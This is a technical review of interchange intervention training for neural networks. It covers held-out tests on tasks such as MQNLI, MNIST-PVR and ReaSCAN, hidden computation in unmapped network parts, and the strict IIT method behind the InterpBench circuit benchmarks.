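The third task, MQNLI, is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The high-level model has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In this example, it first computes that "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread", then combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences.

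Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer language model already trained on a large body of text, on 500,000 of these sentence pairs. They mapped the variable to the activations at the verb of the first sentence, repeating the experiment at different layers. From layer 6 onwards, IIT brought both behavioural accuracy and IIA to about 100 percent. Mapping the variable to the first few layers gave lower accuracy, perhaps because the network had not yet combined enough information from the two sentences. In the digit task, by contrast, only an early layer worked. IIT can install a variable only where the earlier layers can compute it and the later layers can use it.

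Data augmentation replaced the verb phrases in one sentence pair with those from another and used the high-level model to label the new pair. The resulting networks had perfect task accuracy but very low IIA, whereas the same method had produced high scores on both measures in the digit task. This difference makes sense if the mapped part of the image network corresponds closely to a piece of the input. In BERT, each layer mixes information from all the words, so replacing a phrase in the text is very different from replacing the activations at one verb.

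This result shows that training on behaviour alone did not put the variable at the site Geiger and colleagues had chosen. The network might still have computed it somewhere else, so the result does not establish their conclusion that IIT is necessary for a network that is both accurate and interpretable.

An intervention on the input avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on an alignment map. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses this approach on a simplified version of the digit task. The intended high-level model uses each digit's shape, but on the kind of image used in training, using its colour gives the same answers. Image networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones of the same kind. When the researchers changed only the colour or only the shape of one digit, the networks gave different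 answers from the intended model half the time, because they had learned to use colour. No search through their layers would change the conclusion that these networks did not follow the intended model at all. The low IIA of the augmented BERT networks is weaker evidence, because it concerns only one place in the network.

### A low score at one site

Earlier work on the same dataset shows how much the site matters. In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT network that reached 88 percent accuracy on MQNLI without intervention training. They looked for several high-level variables, including the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". For each candidate site, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and performed all one million swaps among them. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave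 the predicted result.

For the object noun phrases, the best site was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence. Only a few sites stored the relation in a way that affected the answer as predicted, so someone who tested a single site could easily have concluded that the network didn't use the relation. Probes did little to narrow the search because they could decode the relation at nearly every site. Subtracting the accuracy of a probe trained on random labels, a standard correction for a probe's own ability to fit data, made no qualitative difference.

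A variable can also be hard to find because it is spread over many neurons. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that individual neurons often play several roles. It uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new axes for the activations and performs swaps along some of them instead of on whole neurons. A network can fail every swap of individual neurons and still pass swaps along the right axes. The 2022 comparison tested sites the researchers had fixed in advance, so its low scores show that the other training methods did not put the variables there. Concluding that the variables were absent would require searching the networks as the 2021 paper did, and preferably with DAS as well.

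The choice of site may also have favoured IIT. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues chose the early quadrants after initial experiments, and in ReaSCAN they found that the choice of map substantially affected performance. If they chose the sites by looking at IIT's results, they tested the probe loss at sites selected to suit IIT. Choosing the best site for each method separately would show how much this matters.

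The kind of probe could matter too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ways of extracting from a network the direction that represents a variable. Probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, could read the variable but failed intervention tests. On a toy transformer, the type of network behind most language models, they failed even when the data covered every possible input. Adding a penalty on large weights, as ridge regression does, gave directions close to those that DAS found. These results are a reason not to generalise from one type of probe to all of them. However, the paper fitted probes to networks that were already trained, so it doesn't show that a penalised probe would make a better training target.

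### Later comparisons on images and X-rays

The 2022 networks were small by current standards, and the researchers knew a correct high-level model for each of the three artificial tasks. This let them label every swap automatically and made the comparison easy to interpret, but most practical tasks have no such model. No later paper appears to have repeated the comparison directly. The closest tests come from research on concept-based models, which predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, along with their final answer. Users can correct a concept inside the model and see whether the answer improves.

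Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared probe training with intervention training on networks that had originally learned without any concept labels. To intervene, they first fitted a probe $q$ to the activations $z$ of one layer. They then looked for new activations $z'$ that were close to $z$ but gave the desired concept values $c'$ according to the probe, by minimising

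$$\lambda\,\text{Loss}\big(q(z'),c'\big)+d(z,z')$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the edit must satisfy the probe. The later layers then computed an answer from $z'$. In intervention training, the researchers adjusted those later layers so that answers after such edits became more accurate. In probe training, they used a probe loss like the one above, which changed the whole network.

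On artificial data whose concepts fully determined the answer, the probe loss made the concepts more readable, raising the average AUROC over ten runs from 0.716 to 0.784. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Intervention training left it at 0.716 because it did not change the layers that produce $z$, but it made interventions, which give the network the right concepts, far more effective. When the concepts captured only part of the relevant information, the other fine-tuning methods, including the probe loss, made interventions less helpful than in the original network.

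The results on chest X-rays are similar. The task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the concepts were specific findings from radiologists' reports. Correcting the concepts didn't improve the original network's answers, but it did after intervention training. Intervention training also raised the network's AUROC when no concepts were corrected, from 0.789 to 0.808. With the probe loss, that AUROC was 0.785, and the readability of the concepts rose only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.748.

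Laguna and colleagues gave the network the true concepts for the same input and checked whether its answer became more accurate. IIT instead swaps in values from a different input and compares the network's answer with that of a high-level model. This difference limits the comparison, because a network can benefit from correct concepts without combining them in any particular way. Intervention training also trained the later layers on edited activations, while the network trained with the probe loss first received them in the test.

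*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) provides evidence on what the later layers rely on. Espinosa Zarlenga trained networks to identify bird species using 22 labelled concepts, too few to determine the species. One type of network had 22 neurons for the concepts and 500 more with no assigned meaning. When it was trained with losses only on its answers and concept predictions, giving it the correct concepts did not improve its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga then added an intervention loss, which trains the network to answer correctly when all the concept neurons are set to their true values. With this loss, correcting concepts improved the answers considerably.

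The final layer's weights changed accordingly. For each species, he compared the five neurons with the largest weights to those of a network that could use only the 22 concepts. On average, 2.01 of the five matched without the intervention loss and 4.31 matched with it, close to the 4.45 shared by two concept-only networks from different training runs. Both types of training included the concept loss, so the difference comes from the added interventions.

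In another experiment he removed the concept loss. He chose 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary network, assigned a concept to each, and overwrote them with the true concept values during training. Nothing in the loss directly required a neuron to represent its concept when he didn't overwrite it, but the neurons still came to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of about 0.81. Training a network to use a variable at a given site also made the variable readable there, whereas training the network to make a variable readable did not reliably lead it to use that variable.

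Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that this happens because training tends to find simple solutions. The interventions train the later layers to read each concept from a particular neuron. The easiest way for the earlier layers to produce correct answers would then be to put the concept in that neuron, since the later layers would have to learn a second way of reading it if it were encoded elsewhere. This hypothesis would also help explain why IIT and the probe loss work well together, since 0.81 is well above chance but below the roughly 0.94 that his networks with a concept loss achieved.

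## Testing with interventions withheld from training

What a network proves by passing a held-out intervention test depends on how far the test's swaps are from the ones used in training.

### What researchers can withhold

The test closest to training uses new pairs of inputs, drawn in the same way as the training pairs, and swaps activations at the same site. A network that passes has not just memorised its training pairs, but its score holds only for the training distribution of interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) builds this limit into its definition of abstraction error, which is always relative to a chosen set of environments and interventions.

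Researchers can also withhold some values of a variable. For example, they might train on images that never have a 2 at the top right, then swap in the activations for a 2. There is a theoretical reason to expect networks to fail this test. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied networks that learn logical functions while one feature is frozen at a single value. For several types of network, they found that the error on the withheld cases depends on the feature's Boolean influence, which is the probability that flipping the feature changes the correct answer. Roughly, a network that has never seen the feature vary learns a simpler function that ignores it, so its error rate on the withheld cases matches how often flipping the feature changes the correct answer.

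Researchers can also withhold combinations from training, such as yellow squares in ReaSCAN. A network that passes can recombine colour and shape, as the high-level model implies. But removing yellow squares from the training inputs isn't enough, because swapping the colours of a yellow circle and a red square during training can recreate the combination.

The IIT loss swaps one variable at a time, so swapping several at once, each from its own source, is new to a network even if training covered every value and every input. The digit task has four variables, which gives 15 possible sets of variables to swap, and single swaps cover four of them. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, sample such interventions by drawing the number of variables first, then which ones, then their values. *Causal Abstraction* defines recursive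 interchange interventions, in which the copied value comes from a run that already contained a swap.

Testing at a new site requires a new alignment map. If IIT has put a variable at layer 6 of BERT, a researcher might look for it at layer 8, fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others. A pass shows that the variable reaches layer 8 in a form that later layers use. A failure is harder to interpret, since the network may already have used the variable by then, or the search may have missed it. (Interventions on parts that no variable maps to test a different claim, that those parts don't matter.)

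The largest departure from training is to test with a different kind of intervention. Zero ablation sets the activations of the mapped part to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs, and steering adds a fixed amount to them. These tests matter to anyone who plans to control a network by editing its activations, but the high-level model often makes no clear prediction about them. In the digit task, for example, the high-level model has no value that corresponds to an average of ten digits. But it does predict that overwriting a quadrant the pointer doesn't select will leave the answer unchanged, whatever the new activations are.

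After one step of IIT, the two-neuron network for "$p$ and $q$" passed all 32 interchange interventions. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes the network answer "false" on every input. This is the same as setting $p$ to false, rather than removing it, because $h_1$ is zero when both inputs are false. Setting $h_1$ to its mean, about 0.28, also gives "false" every time.

Steering exposes a real fault in the same network. On average, $h_1$ is 0.5012 higher when $p$ is true than when it is false, so adding 0.5012 to $h_1$ should make the network treat $p$ as true. This gives the right answer on three of the four inputs. On (true, false), where $p$ is already true, it raises $h_1$ to 1.0024 and the output to 0.13, so the network answers "true" even though $q$ is false.

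Interchange interventions can also fail to detect that an explanation gives a variable the wrong scale. In one of the systems that Méloux and colleagues built, $m=2x$ and the output is $m+3$. Their deliberately wrong explanation has $m=3x$ and an output of $\tfrac{2}{3}m+3$. Swapping $m$ between two inputs has the same effect in both, so IIA did not detect the error. Setting $m$ directly would reveal it, because for $m=6$ the system gives 9 and the explanation predicts 7. The scale therefore matters to anyone who wants to set the variable directly, though not to someone who only swaps activations.

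A network can pass a test that differs greatly from its training and still fail one that differs less. For example, a digit network might ignore every unselected quadrant, no matter how a researcher overwrites it, but still fail on a digit withheld from training.

### A test passed only in training

The clearest failure of this sort is on the MNIST-PVR digit task. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task and the split that withholds certain digits from each answer quadrant, such as 1, 2 and 3 from the top right. All ten digits still appear at the top left, and each withheld digit appears in the other three quadrants.

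Zhang and colleagues trained two standard image networks on this task without any intervention training. When they withheld nothing, both networks reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test images. When they withheld the digits, both still reached 100 percent in training, but their accuracy on the withheld cases fell below chance as training continued. With a pointer of 0, the networks gave very low scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3, which had never been correct for that pointer in training.

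Geiger and colleagues tried two versions of IIT on this split. The untyped version swaps activations only between matching quadrants, such as the top right of two images. Its IIA fell from 99.47 percent on the training data to 16.88 percent on the test data, and it answered only 0.09 percent of the ordinary test images correctly.

Untyped swaps can't correct the false rule that the earlier networks learned. Every swap between two training images puts a digit in a quadrant where it already appears in training images, so the rule "if the pointer is 0 to 3, the answer is never 1, 2 or 3" agrees with the correct label on every untyped swap. A network could therefore follow this rule and still have zero loss on all pairs of training images. The guarantee about zero loss would hold only for the training images.

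The test IIA of 16.88 percent probably comes from swaps that produce combinations training allowed, rather than from partial success on the withheld ones. Moving a 4 from the bottom left of one test image to the top right of another, for instance, can produce an allowed combination. Geiger and colleagues don't describe the test swaps in enough detail to calculate the exact share that do this, but under plausible assumptions it is between 17 and 22 percent. A network that failed on every withheld combination would therefore score about the same as this one. The standard network's test IIA of 20.60 percent is in the same range.

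### What typed swaps add

The main version of IIT adds the swaps between different quadrants. Geiger and colleagues call this version typed, because it treats the four digit variables as having the same type, meaning the same set of possible values. The typed loss covers all 16 ordered choices of a source quadrant and a target quadrant:

$$\sum_{w,\,w'}\;\sum_{b,\,s}\text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(H,b,s,Y_w\to Y_{w'}),\;\text{IntInv}(N,b,s,Q_w\to Q_{w'})\big)$$

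Here $Y_w$ is the variable for the digit in quadrant $w$, $Q_w$ is the matching quadrant of activations, and the arrow means that the source value on the left replaces the base value on the right.

Suppose the pointer in the base is 0 and the source has a 2 at the bottom right. A typed swap can put the activations for that 2 at the top right, which makes 2 the correct answer under the high-level model. The training images never pair a pointer of 0 with this answer. If the allowed digits are equally common in each quadrant, about one typed swap in twelve produces a pointer and answer that never occur together in the training images, so following the false rule increases the loss.

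These swaps are especially useful at this site because ResNet18 has only one convolution layer before it. A convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a 2 produces nearly the same activations at the top right as at the bottom right. When a typed swap moves these activations to the top right, the later layers receive almost what they would receive from a real image with a 2 there, so the withheld images contain little that is new to those layers.

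Typed and untyped IIT use the same site and high-level model, and differ only in the swaps they include. Most of the rise in test IIA from 16.88 to 94.85 percent therefore seems to come from broader coverage of swaps, which is consistent with the success of data augmentation on the same test. The typed network also handles arrangements of digits that it never saw as whole images. This is real generalisation, though the architecture helps by treating a digit in much the same way wherever it appears.

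To measure generalisation to a missing digit, researchers would have to withhold it from the swaps as well. They could allow swaps that put a 1 or a 3 at the top right, drop every swap that puts a 2 there, and then test on 2. A pass would show that the network had extended the pointer rule to a digit that had not appeared in that position in any training image or swap. The published comparison doesn't include this test.

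### Missing directions and longer routes

Geiger and colleagues used two ReaSCAN splits harder than the ones for colour and size. For novel direction, they removed every training example whose target was southwest of the agent. The agent always starts facing east, so reaching such a target takes three left turns. For novel length, they trained only on sequences of up to 10 actions and tested on sequences of 11, 12 or 13. They trained separate networks for each split, using only "walk to" commands. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with the spread in brackets.

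| Training | Behaviour, novel direction | Behaviour, novel length | IIA, novel direction | IIA, novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 (0.00) | 5.72 (3.44) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.21) |
| Probe loss | 0.00 (0.00) | 9.05 (5.28) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.19 (0.05) |
| IIT | 0.26 (0.14) | 10.20 (6.08) | 5.24 (3.07) | 4.75 (2.06) |
| IIT and probe loss | 14.72 (3.54) | 25.82 (0.37) | 11.79 (2.57) | 8.49 (1.53) |

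IIT alone scored higher on IIA than standard training, but it still failed on nearly all of the swaps, with about 5 percent correct on each split. Part of the reason is the strict scoring, which counts a sequence only if every action is right. A network that got each action right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 28 percent of 12-action sequences. But strict scoring can't explain scores this low unless the individual actions were often wrong too.

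If coverage were enough, IIT should have done much better, because swaps can produce the missing direction. The high-level model has separate variables for horizontal and vertical distance. If the target is northwest of the agent in the base input and southeast in the source input, swapping the vertical distance moves the base's target to the southwest, the missing direction, and the high-level model supplies the actions for it.

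Swaps can also create longer routes. If one target is five cells east and one south, and another is one cell east and five south, a swap can produce a route of five cells east and five south. That route takes ten steps and at least one turn, which makes it longer than any training sequence. Geiger and colleagues don't say whether they removed such swaps. If they kept them, the networks trained on examples of the missing cases and still failed.

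One possible explanation is that the swapped states didn't match the states that real inputs produce. In the digit task, the convolution makes the match close, but nothing in the ReaSCAN network ensures that the part mapped to vertical distance represents "south" in the same way when the target is to the west as when it is to the east. The LSTM that writes the actions could learn to handle a "south" from one run joined to a "west" from another, yet receive something quite different when the target really is southwest. If this is right, success in the digit task depended largely on the shared convolution weights and is a poor guide to networks without them.

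Adding the probe loss helped on both splits, perhaps because it encouraged the network to encode each distance more consistently. On longer sequences, the network trained with the combined method answered 25.82 percent of ordinary inputs correctly, but its IIA was only 8.49 percent. The mapped structure therefore explains little of its success on longer routes.

### Running a held-out test

These results suggest a procedure for testing a network trained with IIT.

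1. Fix the alignment map before training. If researchers choose the map by looking at held-out scores, the test is no longer held out.
2. Split the inputs and the kinds of intervention before training. Use the high-level model to work out what each training swap produces, and drop any swap that creates a withheld case. Decide when to stop training with a separate set of examples like the training ones.
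3. Include both swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs whose expected answer differs from the original one. This prevents an intervention with no effect from passing, but it can't catch an intervention that changes answers it should leave alone.
4. Report IIA for each variable and each kind of intervention. If four variables score 100 percent and a fifth scores 50, the average is 90.
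5. Run the same test on a network trained without IIT and, where possible, on one trained with data augmentation that covers the same cases.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds. On novel colours in ReaSCAN, the IIA of networks trained with IIT had a spread of more than nine points over three runs. Testing each network on more pairs would not reduce that.

How many pairs to test depends on how rare a failure the researchers want to detect. If a fraction $p$ of swaps fail, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 pairs and a 95 percent confidence level, the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result satisfies

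$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

If there are no failures in 1,000 pairs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. For other large samples of $n$ pairs without failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$. If the researchers divide the 1,000 pairs equally among five variables, each variable has only 200 pairs, and the bound for each rises to about 1.5 percent.

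The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the pairs. Even there it permits many failures, since 0.3 percent of the possible ordered pairs in the price task is about 180 trillion. Even if every sampled swap passes, the abstraction may not be exact. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates how a single failed swap can refute an exact abstraction, using a network with perfect behavioural accuracy.

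The pairs must also be independent. Running every ordered pair among 32 inputs gives 1,024 interventions, but they all reuse the same 32 inputs. If a swap fails whenever either input has some feature that occurs in 5 percent of inputs, nearly 10 percent of all possible swaps will fail. Yet there is a 19 percent chance that none of the 32 inputs has the feature, in which case the test finds no failures.

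An error that affects a fraction $p$ of inputs takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions to find, whatever the size of the network, unless researchers already know where to look. Méloux and colleagues tested this with transformers that a compiler had built to rank the numbers in a list. They paired each transformer with a high-level model that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one out of $\ell$ lists of length $\ell$. For lengths from 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed to detect the error 95 percent of the time grew in proportion to $\ell$, as they had predicted, even though the transformers also grew.

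### Failures hidden by an average

Even a precise estimate of average IIA doesn't show where the failures are. The untyped digit network would have an IIA of about 95 percent on a mixture of 95 percent training swaps and 5 percent swaps from the withheld data, even though it would fail on most of the withheld swaps.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding such regions. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swapping each high-level variable gives the predicted answer whichever of the two is the base. They test every pair in a sample, then draw a graph in which each input is a point and lines join the consistent pairs. An interchange-consistent subset is a set of inputs that are all joined to one another, so every swap within it succeeds.

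If every pair had to be consistent, one accidental failure would break up a large set, so they look for sets in which at least 98 percent of pairs are consistent. Their search starts from well-connected inputs and adds one input at a time, so it can miss the largest set. They then train a classifier to predict which set an input belongs to. If it succeeds on unseen inputs, the division is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

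They first applied this to GPT-2 small, a language model they trained without interventions to compute "($A$ and $B$) or $C$", with $A$, $B$ and $C$ each true half the time. At one site, the variable for the final answer had an IIA of about 78 percent, which could be mistaken for a slightly noisy version of the right explanation. But the graph split the inputs into two groups, according to whether "$A$ and $B$" was true.

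The split makes sense if the site holds $C$ and not the final answer. When "$A$ and $B$" is false in both inputs, the answer is $C$, so swapping $C$ has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "$A$ and $B$" is true in both, the answer is true whatever the swap does. When it is true in one input and false in the other, the swap fails if $C$ is false in the source, which is half the time. A site that held only $C$ would have an average IIA of about 81 percent, close to the observed figure.

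Li and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt listed ten facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and ended with a question about who had filled a particular container. The high-level model had one variable, the position of the relevant fact in the list. Only 24 percent of the pairs of prompts were interchange-consistent. The high-level model worked well when the fact was among the first three or was the last, and poorly otherwise. A classifier using the network's internal features selected a set of new prompts on which the IIA was 98 percent.

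High scores within a subset can be misleading, though. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that represents the language spoken in a city. The part they found had an IIA of only 14.3 percent on held-out data, but about 98 percent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing would pass. The group in the logic task where "$A$ and $B$" is always true has the same weakness. The high score for the list of facts is more informative, because its subset includes several positions, and swapping one for another should change the answer.

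Li and colleagues also keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that they don't mistake a failure at the task for a failure of the explanation. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain how a finished network gets its right answers. But in a held-out test of IIT, the same filter would discard 99.91 percent of the withheld images for the untyped digit network, and so remove almost all the evidence of the network's failure.

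## Computation in parts of the network the test does not touch

IIT swaps only the parts of a network that the alignment map assigns to a high-level variable. A network can therefore pass every such swap, even on held-out inputs, while other parts do some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues showed that this happens in practice and added a loss to prevent it.

### A perfect score with most of the work elsewhere

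They explain the problem with a network of three nodes that should compute $3x+2$. A node is a part that researchers overwrite as a unit, and only one of the three is on the map. To see how such a network could pass, suppose that

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=2h_1,\qquad h_3=2,\qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2+h_3$$

The high-level model computes $V=3x$ and then adds 2, and the map assigns $V$ to $h_1$. If the base is $x=1$ and the source is $x=5$, swapping $V$ should give 17. In the network, the swap sets $h_1$ to 5, which makes $h_2$ 10 and the output 17. The outputs also match for every other pair, so the IIA is 100 percent.

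But $h_2$ supplies two thirds of $3x$. Swapping $h_2$ alone between the same two inputs gives 1 + 10 + 2 = 13, when the right answer for the base is 5. IIT never performs this swap. The network gets a perfect score even though the high-level model doesn't account for every part that contributes to the output. This matters to anyone who plans to remove the unmapped parts or to use the network as an example of a known mechanism.

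Under Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction, changing only the parts that belong to no high-level variable corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model, so the output must stay the same whatever values those parts take. On a web page about the project, Gupta and colleagues point out that a loss of zero on the mapped swaps can't establish that a network meets this requirement, because IIT ignores the leftover parts. The three-node network, for example, has an IIT loss of zero, but changing $h_2$ changes its output.

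### The strictness loss

Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a penalty for any effect of the unmapped parts. If $U$ is an unmapped part and $y_b$ is the correct output for base $b$, the strictness loss is

$$\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\;\text{IntInv}(N,b,s,U)\big)$$

The label is always the base's answer, so the loss is low only if the source's activations in $U$ do not affect the output. In the example, the loss would penalise the output of 13. Training could remove the fault by changing $h_1$ to $3x$ and $h_2$ to zero.

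For each batch of input pairs, the training loop updates the network's weights three times. It first draws a high-level variable, performs the swap in both models and takes a step to lower the IIT loss. Then it draws one unmapped part, swaps it and takes a step to lower the strictness loss. Finally, it runs the network without a swap and takes a step to lower the behaviour loss, which is the ordinary error in the network's answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

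In a trial on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. With lower weights, swaps in unmapped parts changed the output more often, and with higher weights, IIA fell. Results also depended on the random seed. Over ten seeds and seven tasks, the typical spread was about 8 points for the strict test and 9 for IIA, although some tasks hardly varied.

Gupta and colleagues also considered other remedies, such as freezing the weights outside the circuit (the parts meant to do the work) or stopping gradients from flowing there, but they say that none worked as well. They suggest that the parts outside the circuit, which started with random weights, kept adding noise to the few dimensions that had to carry the signal. The strictness loss made the activations of some of these parts much smaller.

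### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers developed SIIT to make test cases for methods that look for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a computation. They can already build such cases with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The circuit is then known exactly, but most of the weights and activations are zero, which is very unlike a network that has learned from data.

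Gupta and colleagues used the compiled transformers as high-level models and trained new transformers to match them. They mapped attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The new networks had up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually had one or two. Each compiled head was mapped to a random head in the same layer, and the extra heads had no role in the circuit.

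InterpBench contains 85 networks made this way, for tasks such as removing consecutive duplicates or spotting spam from keywords. One more network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Its high-level model is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small. The first step finds the repeated name, the second passes it on, and the third favours all the other names. Each step maps to an entire layer, so this network provides less information about which heads perform it.

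The main evaluation covers 16 of the compiled tasks. Training continued until the networks for these tasks scored 100 percent on both IIA and strict IIA, the share of swaps in unmapped parts that leave the output unchanged. Both scores were measured on validation data drawn at random in the same way as the training data.

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained IIT networks with the same setup but a strictness weight of zero, and these also reached 100 percent IIA. The researchers then swapped each part separately and measured how often the output was wrong for the base input. For the two tasks with numerical answers, they counted an error of 0.05 or more as wrong. In the IIT networks, many unmapped parts changed the output often. In 12 of the 16 SIIT networks, the effect of every unmapped part rounded to 0 percent. In each of the other four, the unmapped part with the largest effect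 changed between 1 and 9 percent of outputs.

Nine percent is surprising for a network that had supposedly reached 100 percent strict IIA. This could happen if validation samples only some of the parts, because a network could then pass before every part had been tested thoroughly.

Unmapped computation also occurs in networks that weren't trained on interventions. In GPT-2 small, the same measure showed that some parts outside the circuit people had found by hand had larger effects than some parts inside it. Swapping the first layer's MLP block, which wasn't part of the original analysis, changed 99.9 percent of outputs.

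The SIIT networks look fairly natural in other respects. On one task, their weight distribution in one layer was far closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's was (a divergence of 0.16, compared with 6.87). But their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until both scores were perfect. A method that ranks connections by their gradients did poorly at finding the circuits, so the training may have changed the networks in a way that affects the tools they are meant to test.

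### Removing the unmapped parts

In the three-node network, $h_3$ is 2 for every input, so swapping it never changes anything and the strictness loss has no effect on it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that unmapped parts can contribute a constant in this way, and that this contribution might vary on inputs from outside the task.

The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with mean ablation, which would leave $h_3$ at its average of 2, and with zero ablation, which would set it to 0 and make every output wrong. The table shows eight of the 16 networks. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of outputs that changed when they intervened on the most influential unmapped part. The last column gives the percentage accuracy when they set all the unmapped parts to their averages at once.

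| Task | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy, all at their averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 9 | 9 | 43 | 0 |
| Fraction of open minus closed brackets | 0 | 0 | 100 | 53 |
| Classify tokens by frequency | 1 | 1 | 11 | 95 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0 | 0 | 7 | 83 |
| Extract unique tokens | 4 | 4 | 11 | 89 |
| Detect spam | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
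| Copy the input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 63 |
| Odd or even word length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 |

For single parts, mean ablation leads to the same conclusion as swaps, but under zero ablation, unmapped parts had some effect in half of the 16 networks. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they add that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

The spam network supports their reply. Swapping its mapped part changed every output tested, while setting the same part to zero changed none. Zero ablation alone would make the part that decides the answer look irrelevant, and less important than an unmapped part that changed 10 percent of outputs. Zero can also be an ordinary value with its own meaning. In the two-neuron network, it meant "false".

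A constant would also explain the two worst results under zero ablation, which come from the only two tasks with numerical answers. In these tasks, removing a constant of just 0.05 counts as a change in the output, whereas in the others a removal counts only if it changes the network's top answer. So the results for single parts show that some of the networks wouldn't work properly without the unmapped parts, but not that those parts carry information about the input.

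The results in the last column are harder to dismiss because they don't involve zero ablation. When all the unmapped parts were set to their average values, nine of the 16 networks fell below 90 percent accuracy and only two stayed at 100 percent. Setting these parts to zero instead did less damage in four of the networks. In the first task, where the answer is a fraction between 0 and 1, about 70 percent of the outputs changed by 0.1 to 0.5.

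Gupta and colleagues attribute these losses partly to the strict numerical criterion and partly to the intervention, since setting many parts to their averages can produce a combination of activations that the network never encounters. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Small effects could add up. Ten parts that each shift the output by 0.04 would all pass the individual tests but could together shift it by 0.4. Several parts could also hold the same information, so that the network can work without any one of them but not without all of them.

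Replacing the activations of all the unmapped parts at once with those from a single other input would help to separate these explanations. The new activations would be consistent with each other, because one real input produced them all. If the network still answered correctly, the unnatural averages probably caused the errors. The published ablations of all the unmapped parts use only averages and zeros.

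### Training against backups

Evan Anders (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, describes how a network trained with the original strictness loss could pass the strict test while still relying on heads that should do nothing. Suppose two unmapped heads duplicate the work of a mapped one, and a later MLP block compares their three outputs and ignores any that differs from the other two. Because the loss swaps only one unmapped head at a time, the other copy is always correct.

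To fix this, he included each unmapped part in the swap with 50 percent probability. With two unmapped heads, training swaps both in a quarter of the steps, and the comparison no longer protects the answer. He also combined the three losses into a single update, which worked after he made the optimiser rely less on earlier gradients.

Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 compiled tasks they added after the main evaluation. Nearly all of the new networks' IIA and strict IIA scores are 99.9 percent or higher. It is unclear whether the changes fixed the losses in the last column of the table, because those ablations cover only the original 16 networks. The backup mechanism is also a conjecture that Anders did not demonstrate in a trained network.

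Even if the unmapped heads do nothing, we still don't know how a mapped head works internally. One set of a head's weights determines which tokens it reads and another determines what it copies from them, but SIIT doesn't specify how the computation should be split between the two. The circuit is therefore "known" only at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks.

### How many good networks the method yields

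Anders reviewed the first InterpBench networks and concluded that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. The five he considered most robust are the first five in the table. Zero-ablating the unmapped parts had an effect in all five, but had none in eight of the other networks. A count over all 16 networks may therefore make the separation look cleaner than it is on the tasks that require the most computation.

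In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the set because they needed more examples to train a tool that predicts circuits. They took 30 candidate programs from TracrBench, an existing collection, and applied the same SIIT procedure. One didn't compile within their time limit. Of the 29 networks they trained, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which left eight.

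The 21 failures show that SIIT can fail at the basic task of training a network to give correct ordinary answers. They aren't evidence of hidden computation, because this check covers only those answers. The programs may have been unusually hard, since InterpBench had already taken 59 from the same collection, or the training may have needed more adjustment for each task. Either way, the 86 published networks give little idea of how often a new attempt will succeed.

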